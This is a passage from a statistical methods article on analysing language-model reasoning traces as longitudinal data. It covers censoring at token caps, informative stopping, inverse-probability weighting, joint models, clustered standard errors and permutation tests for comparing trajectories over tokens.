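| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
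| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 91.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

The weaker configurations mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while the stronger ones more often ran out of tokens. Gemma4 31B is an exception, since it gave the most correct answers and very rarely ran out of tokens. But if we looked only at finished responses, it would rank below both Qwen3.5 models.

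Jiang and colleagues score the predictions with the integrated Brier score. This is the squared difference between the predicted probability of an ending and the actual outcome (0 or 1) at each token budget, averaged over responses, both kinds of ending and all budgets. A lower score means better predictions.

| Model | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0910 |
| Hazards constant over tokens | 0.0939 |
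| No question features | 0.0973 |
| Neither (intercepts only) | 0.0996 |

The full model improved on the simplest one by about 9%, and more of the gain came from the question features than from the shape of the hazard. At the cap, the model's average prediction for correct endings was close to the truth, but it predicted too few wrong endings and too many unfinished responses.

The full model scored 0.0734 on the validation questions used for tuning, much better than its 0.0910 on the final held-out set. Much of the gap probably arose because the validation questions' difficulty and subject labels had already helped define the ten features. Analysts who learn features or a probe from labels should do so separately within each split.

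### Length as a first arrival, and as a trait

CRATER uses only what is known before the model starts writing. *Fuel Gauge* follows a single trace as it grows. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model generates the closing marker at step $i$, given everything it has written so far, the chance that the trace ends at step $n$ is

$$P(N = n) = p_n \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}(1 - p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is a hazard for a single text instead of a population. CRATER's hazards are smooth, while $p_i$ is nearly zero at almost every step until the model is about to stop. Averaging these late spikes over many traces gives a smooth curve.

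Because $p_i$ gives so little warning of the end, *Fuel Gauge* trains a small network to use the eight most recent hidden states at one layer to estimate the fraction of the trace that remains. It then fits a straight line, starting from 1, to the estimates so far and predicts that the trace will end where the line reaches zero. If the line has fallen to 0.8 by token 1,000, the predicted length is 5,000 tokens. The training set was only 200 traces from a general-knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, the relative error was 0.32 for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for a rule that assumes every trace has the average length.

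That rule is a weak baseline because it keeps predicting the average length even for a trace that has already passed it. A fairer baseline would be the mean length of traces that reached the current token, which an analyst can calculate from the survival curve if few traces are capped. The error is also an average over every token of every trace, so longer traces count more, and predictions just before the end count as much as early ones.

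Intervening on the hidden states gives better evidence that the signal affects trace length. Pushing the states in the direction that raised the network's reading made traces longer, and pushing them the other way made traces shorter. The states therefore contain information about when a trace will end, so endings are unlikely to be independent of the trajectories an analyst wants to compare.

Length can also be treated as a trait of the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, borrow an approach that psychologists use for test takers' accuracy and response times. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and a speed $\tau_i$. For question $j$, with $\Phi$ as the normal distribution function,

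$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j), \qquad \log T_{ij} \sim N(\omega_j - \varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j).$$

The remaining parameters describe the question, and a correlation $\rho$ links ability to speed. Xu and colleagues fitted this to 138 combinations of model and prompt on four mathematics benchmarks. The correlation was strongly negative, so more able models wrote longer traces, and it was stronger on harder benchmarks. The average error in predicting whether a model would answer new questions correctly was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for a version that ignored length.

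More able models write longer traces than weaker ones. This is compatible with the finding in *ShorterBetter* that wrong answers have longer traces, because that finding compares attempts by one model at the same question. The equations cannot represent this within-model pattern, because they treat accuracy and length as independent once ability, speed and the question are fixed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that long but mistaken reasoning may violate their assumptions.

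They also capped traces at 10,240 tokens, but their likelihood has no term for censoring, so it treats a trace that reached the cap as if it had ended there. This understates length most for slow models on hard questions. The remedy, which CRATER uses, is to replace the density of $\log T_{ij}$ for a capped trace with the probability that $\log T_{ij}$ exceeds $\log 10{,}240$.

### When an answer becomes stable

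The same methods work for events inside a trace, such as the token at which a readable answer stops changing. Once a trace ends on its own, the event can no longer occur, so ending is a competing outcome. The event time is censored if the trace reaches the cap before the event occurs.

Suppose 30 of 100 traces settle on an answer by token 1,000 and 20 others end without settling. Of the 50 that continue, 25 settle by token 2,000. The cumulative incidence is then 55%. Treating the 20 early endings as censored gives $1 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$, and dropping those traces gives 69%. Both errors grow with the number of traces that end early, so they can create a difference between groups that settle equally often.

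*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) plots curves of this kind for addition problems, comparing three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saved after successive stages of training. Dalton took traces on 45 four-digit and 32 six-digit problems, cut each one at natural boundaries such as headings and sentences, and asked all three versions for an immediate answer at every cut. A trace counts as committed from the first boundary after which every recorded answer is correct.

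Across the combinations of problem size, writer and reader, the share of traces that had committed ranged from 0% to 18.8% halfway through, from 0% to 44.4% at the 80% mark, and from 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. Traces that never commit stay in the denominator, so these shares are cumulative incidences.

However, the definition makes late commitment more likely. A trace that commits at the halfway point must give correct answers at all the boundaries in its second half, while one that commits at the last boundary needs only a single correct answer. Suppose each trace has 20 boundaries and each answer independently has a 0.6 probability of being correct. Then 0.4% of traces are committed at the halfway point, 8% at the 80% mark and 60% at the end. The answers in Dalton's data were not random in this way, since accuracy was often high before any reasoning, fell in the middle and recovered late.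 But a late rise in the commitment curve doesn't by itself show that the models settle late. Dalton also warns that interrupting a calculation can make the model give a partial result even when it has the information for the right answer.

The curves include only traces that finished. This could matter a great deal, because in another of Dalton's datasets the final version finished only 33 of 128 six-digit problems within 2,048 tokens, while the earliest version finished all of them. If 80% of the finished traces had committed and none of those cut off at the limit had, only about 21% of all attempts would have committed.

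An analyst can avoid several of these problems by defining settling as holding the same answer for a fixed stretch, say the next 300 tokens, rather than until the end of the trace. This sets the same standard at every position and lets capped traces contribute data until 300 tokens before the cap. Time should be measured in tokens from the start of the trace. Settling on a wrong answer needs its own curve, because otherwise a trace that settles on a wrong answer looks the same as one that keeps switching answers.

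## Comparing trajectories when ending depends on the trajectory

An analyst can study scores and endings separately only if traces end for reasons unrelated to their scores. That isn't true in condition A of the running example, where most of the traces that end at token 1,000 have low scores. Losing them raises the mean of the still-running traces from 0.40 to 0.52. Medical statisticians have several ways to correct for this, all of which depend on an assumption about the unobserved scores.

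### Why ending is usually informative

A score can be related to ending through a shared cause, such as the difficulty of the question, or because the state that the probe reads makes the model stop. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, tested the second possibility on a distilled reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. In traces that reached the right answer, they found the point after which the model's probability for the answer's first token stayed above 0.9. They subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it, then added the resulting direction, at various strengths, to the hidden states during generation.

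Adding more of the direction made the traces shorter. The correlation between strength and length was −0.60 at layer 6 and −0.82 at layer 18. When the states were pushed the opposite way, the model did not stop at all. Because the direction separates late positions from early ones, adding it predictably makes a model behave as if it were near the end. A score along this direction therefore partly measures how soon the trace will stop.

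Other scores may have no such effect. Jayabahu and Adeleke also built a direction from a guessing game, and it separated its two classes about as well as the halt vector separated its own (AUROC 0.78 and 0.76). Adding it at layer 6 left length almost unchanged, with a correlation of +0.09. An analyst therefore has to check each score, for example by testing whether its value at token 500 predicts which traces end in the next 500 tokens.

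### Missing at random, in terms of traces

Statisticians use a classification that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Applied to traces, its three categories are:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of stopping has nothing to do with the scores, seen or unseen. A server crash that kills runs at arbitrary moments would qualify. So would the endings in condition B, where a fifth of the easy traces and a fifth of the hard ones stop at token 1,000.
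- **Missing at random.** The chance of stopping depends on the scores so far, but among traces with the same scores so far, it doesn't depend on what the later scores would have been. The endings in A qualify, because the score before token 1,000 reveals whether a trace is easy or hard.
- **Missing not at random.** Even among traces with identical recorded histories, those that stop would have gone on to score differently from those that continue.

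*An Efficient Doubly-robust Imputation Framework for Longitudinal Dropout* (2023) writes the middle condition for patients who leave a trial and don't return. For traces it is

$$P(\text{stop in interval } k \mid \text{all scores}) = P(\text{stop in interval } k \mid \text{scores before } k),$$

where both sides refer to traces still running when the interval begins. If this condition fails, the mean isn't identified without further assumptions, as *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) points out.

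The observed scores alone can't establish whether the scores after a trace ends are missing at random. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) discusses a construction by Molenberghs and colleagues that takes a model in which missingness depends on unseen values and produces another with exactly the same distribution of observed data, in which the data can be missing at random. Two analysts could therefore fit the same traces equally well and disagree about every score after the traces end.

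### Weighting by the chance of continuing

If endings are missing at random, an analyst can let the traces that continue stand in for similar ones that stopped. This is inverse-probability weighting, which Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao extended to repeated measurements in *Analysis of Semiparametric Regression Models for Repeated Outcomes* (1995). The steps are:

1. Divide the token axis into intervals, say 500 tokens each.
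2. For each interval, take the traces running at its start and fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts which of them are still running at its end. The predictors are the score so far (its current level and recent slope) and anything else known by then, such as the difficulty of the question.
3. Multiply each trace's predicted chances. If $p_{ik}$ is trace $i$'s chance of getting through interval $k$, its chance of reaching the end of interval $K$ is $\pi_i = p_{i1}\,p_{i2}\cdots p_{iK}$.
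4. Give each trace still running a weight of $w_i = 1/\pi_i$ and calculate the weighted mean, $\sum w_i s_i / \sum w_i$.

In the running example, every trace survives until token 1,000, so only one interval matters. At token 1,500 the calculation is:

| Condition and question type | Still running | Chance of continuing | Weight | Traces represented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.2 |
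| A, hard | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.6 |
| B, easy | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.2 |
| B, hard | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.6 |

Each of the 10 easy traces left in A gets a weight of 5 because it represents itself and four that ended. The weighted mean is $(50 \times 0.2 + 50 \times 0.6)/100 = 0.40$ in both conditions, so the false difference of 0.12 disappears.

The analyst should then check that the weights at every token add up to roughly the number of traces that started, and that the weighted share of easy questions stays near its original 50%. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is a useful measure of lost precision. It is 80 in B, where all the weights are equal, but only 32 in A, where 50 traces are still running. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce this loss, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 2.5, the weighted mean in A would be 0.47.

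Agreement between the weighted and unweighted results isn't reassuring by itself. *Missing data approaches in longitudinal studies of aging* found that weighting for loss to follow-up gave results similar to leaving out the people who were lost. It suggests three possible reasons, which are that the people lost were typical, the weighting model was wrong, or the model lacked important predictors. In condition A, a continuation model that left out both score and difficulty would give every trace a 0.5 chance of continuing and a weight of 2, so the mean would stay at 0.52.

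Weighting also requires positivity, which means every kind of trace has some chance of continuing. *ThinkRouter* (2026) uses a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. If entropy is the score under study, a trace that satisfies the rule has no chance of continuing, so its weight is undefined and no remaining trace can represent it.

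### Predicting the missing scores

The alternative to weighting is to fill in the scores that the ended traces would have had, as the maximum-likelihood model described earlier does. In A, this means filling in 0.2 for the 40 easy traces that ended and 0.6 for the 10 hard ones, and the mean is again 0.40.

The two methods agree because they use the same information. Kurland and colleagues note that giving extra weight to people who resemble the dropouts is similar to imputing the dropouts' data, and that under some conditions the results are identical. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2026) describes the same equivalence for survival curves. Suppose one trace ends at token 1,000, a server crash stops a second at 2,000, and a third ends at 3,000. Kaplan–Meier in effect assigns the third trace's ending to the interrupted trace, because only the third outlasted it. Dropping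 the interrupted trace and counting the third twice gives the same curve.

With real data the two methods can give different estimates, because one needs a correct model of whether a trace continues and the other needs a correct model of later scores. Doubly robust methods combine the two models and give the right mean in large samples if either is correct.

None of these methods can correct for a cause of stopping that is missing from the data. Suppose 100 traces all score 0.4 until token 1,000. In half of them, the model has just confirmed an answer, and the scores would drop to 0.2 if the traces continued. In the other half, it has just found a mistake, and the scores would rise to 0.6. Then 40 traces in the first group and 10 in the second end. Because the histories are identical, every remaining trace gets a weight of 2, and the weighted mean at token 1,500 is 0.52. Imputation also predicts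 0.52 for every ended trace. The mean without any stopping would be 0.40.

Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, measured this kind of failure by using inverse-probability weights to score survival predictions in simulations with known event times. With about half the records censored, the error grew as the link between censoring and the event became stronger. With the link held fixed, it grew quickly once more than about 80% of the records were censored, because a few heavily weighted records dominated the result. Their replacement method reduced the error by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets, but it requires the analyst to assume a form for the link.

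### The model's own stopping probabilities

Language models have an advantage over patients here. At every token the model computes a probability for the closing marker, and the software then draws the next token at random. Given the whole text so far, stopping is a random draw with a known probability, so endings are missing at random by construction. If $q_{ik}$ is the probability of the closing marker at token $k$ of trace $i$, the exact weight for a trace that has passed token $t$ is

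$$w_i(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1}{1 - q_{ik}}.$$

The probabilities must be the ones used for sampling, after any temperature scaling or filtering of unlikely tokens. The weighted mean then estimates what the average would be if the experimenter blocked the closing marker throughout and had the model sample from the other tokens.

These weights are often useless. The probability of stopping is close to zero almost everywhere, then rises sharply when the model is about to finish. If it reaches 0.99 at the first natural stopping place, one trace in 100 continues, with a weight of 100. If it reaches 0.99 again 300 tokens later, a trace that passes both places has a weight of 10,000. When the software always picks the most likely token, the stopping probability is always 0 or 1, and weighting is impossible.

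This also casts doubt on moderate weights. A continuation model based on one probe score may produce them only because the score contains little of the information that determines when a trace stops. Leaving that information out is a problem if it is related to later scores, as it often will be. Adding more of the hidden state makes the assumption more plausible and the weights more extreme. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a linear model that uses a hidden state to estimate how far through its reasoning a trace is. A continuation model with access to the full state could therefore predict many endings almost with certainty.

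### What the weighted mean describes

The weighted mean describes the traces as they would have been if none had stopped. This quantity makes sense when an outside event interrupts something that would have continued. Kurland and colleagues give the example of patients with liver tumors who leave a study because they receive a transplant. It is reasonable to ask how their tumor markers would have developed without one.

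A token cap is similar if some comparable traces have a higher cap. But after a natural ending, the weighted mean describes the "immortal cohort" discussed earlier.

When some traces end naturally and others hit a cap, an analyst can weight for the cap alone. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* similarly weights for dropout but not death, to estimate the average among people still alive. Suppose 20 of the 40 hard traces that pass token 1,000 in A hit a cap at token 1,200. At token 1,500, 10 easy and 20 hard traces remain, with a plain mean of 0.47. Doubling the weight of the hard ones gives 0.52, which is the still-running mean without the cap. Weighting for natural endings as well gives 0.40, which is also correct but measures a different quantity.

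Raising a cap is often the better remedy. *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (2026) studies simulations that run until they reach one of two final states or exceed a time budget. The finished runs overrepresent whichever outcome arrives faster. Suppose half of all traces would eventually be correct, but 90% of the correct traces and only 50% of the incorrect ones finish before the cap. Among finished traces, 64% would then be correct. Weighting the correct ones by $1/0.9$ and the incorrect ones by $1/0.5$ would restore the true 50%, but calculating these weights requires knowing how long the unfinished traces would have run. When those durations are unknown, the paper suggests that a longer budget may work better than more short runs.

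### Comparisons that need no imagined continuation

The simplest alternative is to compare traces of the same type, such as easy with easy and hard with hard. In the running example, this shows no difference between the conditions. Like the length bands described earlier, it uses only observed scores.

Another option is landmark analysis, in which the analyst picks a token, keeps the traces still running there, and predicts what happens next using only what is known by then. The landmark here is a fixed time, unlike the text events used as landmarks for alignment. In condition A, 80% of the traces scoring 0.2 at token 500 will have ended by token 1,000, compared with 20% of those scoring 0.6. In condition B, the figure is 20% for both. The conditions really differ in how ending depends on the score, but the plot of still-running means shows this as a change in the score itself.

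Landmark analysis also prevents the common mistake of grouping traces by an event that may happen late. Suppose half the traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 4,000, and all backtrack at random, on average once per 2,000 tokens. The short traces have a 39% chance of backtracking at least once, and the long ones 86%. Long traces would then make up 69% of those that ever backtrack and 18% of those that never do. Backtracking would appear to lengthen the reasoning, and to cause errors if long traces are more often wrong. Grouping the traces by whether they backtrack before token 500 removes the problem, because the chance of doing so is 22% for both lengths.

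*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a landmark analysis, although it doesn't use the term. It records hidden states at token 150 and trains linear probes on them to predict whether the reasoning will eventually converge. The probe on the best of 28 layers reached an AUROC of 0.608 ± 0.080. This is weak evidence of an early signal, because the best of 28 noisy results would probably be somewhat above 0.5 even if there were no signal.

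Each landmark result applies only to the traces that reach that landmark. If a probe's AUROC rises between token 500 and token 5,000, the signal may have become stronger, or the remaining traces may be easier to tell apart.

A researcher interested in how reasoning finishes can measure time backward from the end of each trace. *Backward estimation of stochastic processes with failure events as time origins* (Chan and Wang, 2010) develops a method for doing this with medical costs, which tend to rise shortly before death.

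Choosing a period $\tau_0$ in advance and including only traces that last at least that long keeps the mix of traces the same at every distance from the end within that period. With $\tau_0 = 800$ tokens, the backward mean in the running example is 0.40 at every distance in both conditions. If the plot continued past 1,000 tokens before the end, only the long traces would remain, and the mean would be 0.52 in A and 0.40 in B.

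Their method also handles caps. In its simplest form, the average score $u$ tokens before the end is

$$\hat\mu(u) = \frac{\sum_i s_i(T_i - u)/\hat G(T_i)}{\sum_i 1/\hat G(T_i)},$$

where the sums cover traces that ended naturally after at least $\tau_0$ tokens, and $\hat G(T_i)$ is the estimated chance that a trace's cap is above $T_i$. Suppose 50 traces end at token 1,000 with a score of 0.2, and 50 would end at token 3,000 with a score of 0.6. A random half of each group has a cap of 2,000, and the rest have a cap of 4,000. The traces that finish are 50 short ones and 25 long ones, with an average final score of 0.33. Each long one gets a weight of 2, which brings the average to the correct 0.40.

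The method requires the caps to be unrelated to the traces, but no relationship between a trace's scores and its natural length will bias it. It can't describe traces longer than the highest cap. With a single cap, all the weights equal 1, and the result covers only traces that finish within that cap.

### Joint models

A joint model describes the scores and the endings together. Henderson, Diggle and Dobson (2000), in *Joint modelling of longitudinal measurements and event time data*, formulated a general class of such models. Tsiatis and Davidian (2004), in *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, review the field, which grew partly out of HIV trials that tracked patients' immune cell counts, and Dimitris Rizopoulos's 2012 textbook covers the methods with examples in R. A basic version for traces has three equations:

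$$X_i(t) = a_i + b_i t, \qquad s_i(t) = X_i(t) + \varepsilon_i(t), \qquad h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\gamma X_i(t) + \eta Z_i}.$$

The first is a mixed model in which each trace has its own underlying level $a_i$ and slope $b_i$, called random effects. The second adds noise to give the recorded score. The third is the hazard of a natural ending, which depends on the current underlying score and on covariates $Z_i$, such as difficulty. The random effects appear in both the score and the hazard, so a trace's length helps estimate its level and slope, and its scores help predict its length.

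The link parameter $\gamma$ describes how strongly ending depends on the score. Each 0.1 increase in the score multiplies the hazard by $e^{0.1\gamma}$. In condition A, the share of traces that end at token 1,000 is 80% at a score of 0.2 and 20% at 0.6. If these endings came from a hazard acting over a short interval, $\gamma$ would be about −4.9 and this multiplier would be about 0.61. In condition B, $\gamma$ is zero, and the joint model separates into two ordinary models that an analyst can fit independently.

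A nonzero $\gamma$ indicates that the score is associated with stopping, but it doesn't establish that the score makes the model stop, because difficulty could affect both. Steering experiments like those in *The Halt Vector* are a better test of cause.

Because the recorded scores contain noise, putting them directly into the hazard equation would bias $\gamma$ toward zero. If the noise has the same variance as the real differences between traces, a weak link would look roughly half as strong as it is. Some analysts fit the mixed model first and put its estimates of $X_i(t)$ into the hazard equation. Tsiatis and Davidian report that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, whereas fitting both parts together accounts for the noise.

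Modeling $X_i(t)$ as a straight line for each trace also assumes that only the broad trend affects when the trace ends. Tsiatis and Davidian describe other models, including those of Henderson and colleagues, that add a random process for shorter-term fluctuations, so that a brief dip or rise can affect the hazard. Reasoning traces probably need such a process. *ROM* (2026) trained a probe to separate the 20 tokens before the end of a model's first correct solution from the 20 after it. The probe's score rose at that boundary instead of drifting upward, and a straight line would smooth the rise away.

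If some traces end naturally and others are cut off, each kind of ending may need its own hazard. *Accommodating informative dropout and death* presents a joint model with separate hazards for patients' withdrawal and death. A length cap fixed in advance needs no hazard, but a rule that stops traces when they seem stuck in a loop does.

Joint models can't reveal a trace's scores after it ends either, because they only extend the trace along its estimated line. For natural endings, an analyst can use the model to estimate $\gamma$ or the average among traces still running, and ignore the extrapolated mean.

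### Testing the assumption with a pattern-mixture model

Since the data can't confirm what would have happened after a trace ended, an analyst can vary the assumption about it and see when the conclusion changes. Pattern-mixture models are convenient for this. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) contrasts them with selection models. A selection model specifies the distribution of the scores, then the chance of stopping given the scores. A pattern-mixture model first specifies how many traces stop at each point, then the distribution of the scores within each of those groups. The analyst therefore states the unverifiable assumption explicitly, as a claim about the groups that stopped.

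In condition A, the 50 traces that ended had a mean score of 0.28, and the 50 still running have a mean of 0.52. Suppose the ended traces would have scored $\delta$ higher at token 1,500 than their earlier values predict. The overall mean is

$$0.5 \times 0.52 + 0.5 \times (0.28 + \delta) = 0.40 + 0.5\,\delta.$$

In B, where only 20 traces ended, it is $0.40 + 0.2\,\delta$. The difference between the conditions is therefore $0.3\,\delta$. An unseen shift of 0.1 would create a difference of 0.03, and a shift of 0.4 would produce the 0.12 seen in the still-running means. If the shift could differ between the conditions, the analyst should vary it separately in each.

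The shift can also come from a concrete scenario. *Multiply robust estimators in longitudinal studies with missing data under control-based imputation* (2021) uses one called jump-to-reference, in which patients who leave the treated group then progress like the control group. A researcher comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model could similarly assume that the fine-tuned model's capped traces would have continued like the base model's.

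These calculations are most useful for caps, where the missing scores would have existed.

### Many tokens and many dimensions

Medical joint models usually handle a few measurements per patient, while a trace may have thousands of tokens, each with a hidden state of thousands of coordinates. Giving each of 5,120 coordinates its own level and slope would require 10,240 random effects per trace, and their covariance matrix would have about 52 million separate entries. The analyst therefore has to reduce the activations to a few scores before fitting the joint model, and the model of endings can't use any information lost in that step.

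Using fewer tokens takes less computation. It also better suits most joint models, which treat the noise in different measurements as independent, an assumption that is more plausible for scores 100 tokens apart than for neighboring ones. Grouping the endings into intervals saves time too. One of the methods that Tsiatis and Davidian review refits the mixed model at every distinct ending time, which could require a thousand fits for a thousand traces. Intervals of 500 tokens, with a cap of 16,000, would reduce that to 32 fits.

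### Forcing a trace to continue

An experimenter can also force a model to keep writing. *VERS* (2026) describes budget forcing, a technique from an earlier system, s1, which cuts the reasoning short or appends the word "Wait" to prolong it. Blocking the closing marker is a smaller change than appending "Wait", because the model still generates every word. It also directly produces the traces that the exact stopping probabilities would describe, without any extreme weights.

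However, the forced text may be unusual, because every token that continues the reasoning may be unlikely at the point where the model would normally end it. If the experimenter appends "Wait", the hidden states also reflect that word, and a probe trained to detect doubt could respond to the word alone.

Extra reasoning can also change the answer. In the model that Jayabahu and Adeleke studied, the median trace was about 3,700 tokens long, but a measure of the model's confidence had leveled off by about 1,650. Compared with stopping at the best point in each trace, continuing to the natural end turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer into a right one on 5.1%. These traces were not forced to continue past their natural end, but forcing could plausibly have the same effect. A trace that was correct at its natural end might then contribute late scores from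 reasoning that had gone wrong, so an analyst should mark forced tokens and plot them separately from natural ones.

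## Testing whether two groups of trajectories differ

To tell whether the gap between two average curves is larger than chance would produce, an analyst needs to know how many independent observations the study contains. That number is usually far smaller than the number of traces.

### Questions as the unit of replication

Neighboring tokens in a trace have similar scores, and so do traces that answer the same question. The design effect measures how much the similarity between traces inflates the variance of an overall mean. With $m$ traces per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between traces from the same question, it is

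$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 500 questions, 32 traces per question and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 10.3. The 16,000 traces therefore give about as much information on the overall mean as 1,550 independent traces, and a standard error that ignores the grouping by question is 3.2 times too small. Eight traces per question, a quarter as many, would be equivalent to 1,290 independent traces, and an unlimited number per question would be equivalent to only $500/0.3 \approx 1{,}667$.

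*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks. The clustered standard error equals the ordinary one if scores within a cluster are unrelated, and using it is equivalent to counting each cluster as a single observation if the scores are identical.

Mixing up the units can also change what a result describes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the share of the 1,640 responses judged that harmful can't be calculated from the published figures.

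A bootstrap should follow the same grouping. The analyst draws 500 questions with replacement, keeps every trace from each question drawn, recalculates the whole curve, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. If the analysis aligns the traces, the alignment should be redone in each repetition. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way.

The method needs enough questions, since each question is a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. It puts the real false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the central limit theorem, including clustered ones, can fail on small benchmarks. One year of AIME has only 30 questions, and a comparison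 of correct with incorrect traces can't use all of them.

### Permuting labels within questions

A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. To compare correct and incorrect traces, the test has to shuffle labels only among traces of the same question. Shuffling across questions could detect a difference that exists only because correct traces tend to come from easier questions. This matters in practice, because ordinary probes lost most of their apparent predictive power when He and colleagues evaluated them within questions.

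A question can contribute only if its traces include both right and wrong answers. If the model gets a question right 99% of the time, the chance of sampling no wrong traces is 72% with 32 traces and 95% with five. If it gets the question right 90% of the time, the chance is 3% with 32 traces and 59% with five. The conclusion therefore applies only to questions that this model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and the number of traces sampled affects which of those are included. These questions will usually differ between two models, so a comparison of the models should use only questions that have both outcomes for both.

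The analyst can shuffle within questions in two ways, which test different hypotheses. Shuffling the labels of individual traces tests whether outcome is related to trajectory in any of these questions. Alternatively, the analyst can calculate one difference curve per question, correct minus incorrect, and reverse the sign of whole curves at random. This tests whether the average difference is zero across questions like these, assuming the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if there were no effect.

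The choice between shuffling individual traces and flipping the sign of each question's whole difference curve matters if the difference varies between questions. Suppose each question has 16 correct and 16 incorrect traces, scores within a question have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions. Shuffling individual traces would make the average difference appear significant about 24% of the time, however many questions there are. Flipping signs would keep this false positive rate near 5%.

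EEG researchers often do the equivalent with participants in place of questions. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli* averages each participant's trials within each condition, then swaps the condition labels within participants 5,000 times. The same method works for comparing two prompts or two models on the same questions. Because both answer every question, no question has to be dropped for lack of a wrong answer.

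### False positives along the token axis

Testing for a difference at every position along the trajectories can produce many false positives. If an analyst divides 4,000 tokens into 400 bins and tests each at the 5% level, there will be 20 false positives on average when the groups don't differ. Because neighboring bins are correlated, these false positives cluster into stretches that look like real effects, instead of being scattered like noise as they would be if the bins were independent.

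Suppose the scores move together in blocks of 20 bins. The average is still 20 false positives, but they occur in whole blocks of 200 tokens. The chance of at least one such block is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so here the difference in a bin must reach 3.84 standard errors to be significant. That is too strict because this example contains only 20 independent tests, which need a threshold of about 3.02. Cutting the same tokens into 4,000 bins would raise the Bonferroni threshold further without adding any information.

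Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among significant results, is less strict but gives weaker support for claims about where in a trace the groups differ. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, simulated 20 time points with a real effect in only the last five. As that effect grew, the chance of at least one false positive among the other 15 rose well above 5%. Strong differences late in a trace could therefore make chance differences earlier in the trace look significant.

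### The maximum-statistic test

A better correction uses the data to learn how correlated the bins are. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) describes permutation tests that do this for brain images. For correct and incorrect traces, the steps are:

1. Fix the clock, the window and the score before looking at the difference.
2. For each question $q$ and bin $t$, subtract the mean of the incorrect traces from the mean of the correct ones to get $D_q(t)$.
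3. In each bin, divide the average difference by its standard error, where $n_t$ is the number of questions and $\text{SD}_t$ is the standard deviation of their differences:
$$Z(t) = \frac{\bar D(t)}{\text{SD}_t / \sqrt{n_t}}.$$
4. Reverse the signs of a random half or so of the questions, by tossing a coin for each. Every bin of a question changes sign together, which preserves the correlation along the curve.
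5. Recalculate $Z(t)$ in every bin and save only the largest absolute value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 perhaps 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the saved values is the threshold, and every bin where the original $|Z(t)|$ exceeds it is significant.

If the groups don't differ, about 5% of studies will have any bins above the threshold. In Rousselet's simulation, the false-positive rate in bins without an effect stayed stable even when other bins had a strong effect. The analyst can therefore interpret individual bins, although a weak difference spread over many bins may never reach the threshold.

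### Clusters, intervals, envelopes and bands

Cluster-based tests are better at finding weak, broad differences. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007) is the standard reference. The analyst marks every bin that passes an ordinary 5% test, joins adjacent marked bins into clusters, and adds up the test statistics in each cluster. The analyst then uses the permutations to estimate how large the largest cluster sum would be by chance.

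The resulting p-value applies to the whole cluster. If a cluster runs from token 1,200 to token 2,600, the test supports the claim that the groups differ somewhere, but not that they begin to differ at token 1,200. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, point out that researchers often make the stronger claim anyway.

Rousselet measured how far off such starting points are. In each of 10,000 simulated experiments, he compared 50 trials of noise with 50 trials of noise plus a signal that began at 160 milliseconds and peaked at 250. The table gives the results for five methods. Change-point detection estimates when the mean and variance of the series of test statistics change.

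| Method | Median error (ms) | Average absolute error (ms) | Estimates that were too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change point | 24 late | 25 | 5.6% |
| Cluster sum | 34 late | 34 | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth, a variant with a p-value at each point | 40 late | 42 | 3% |
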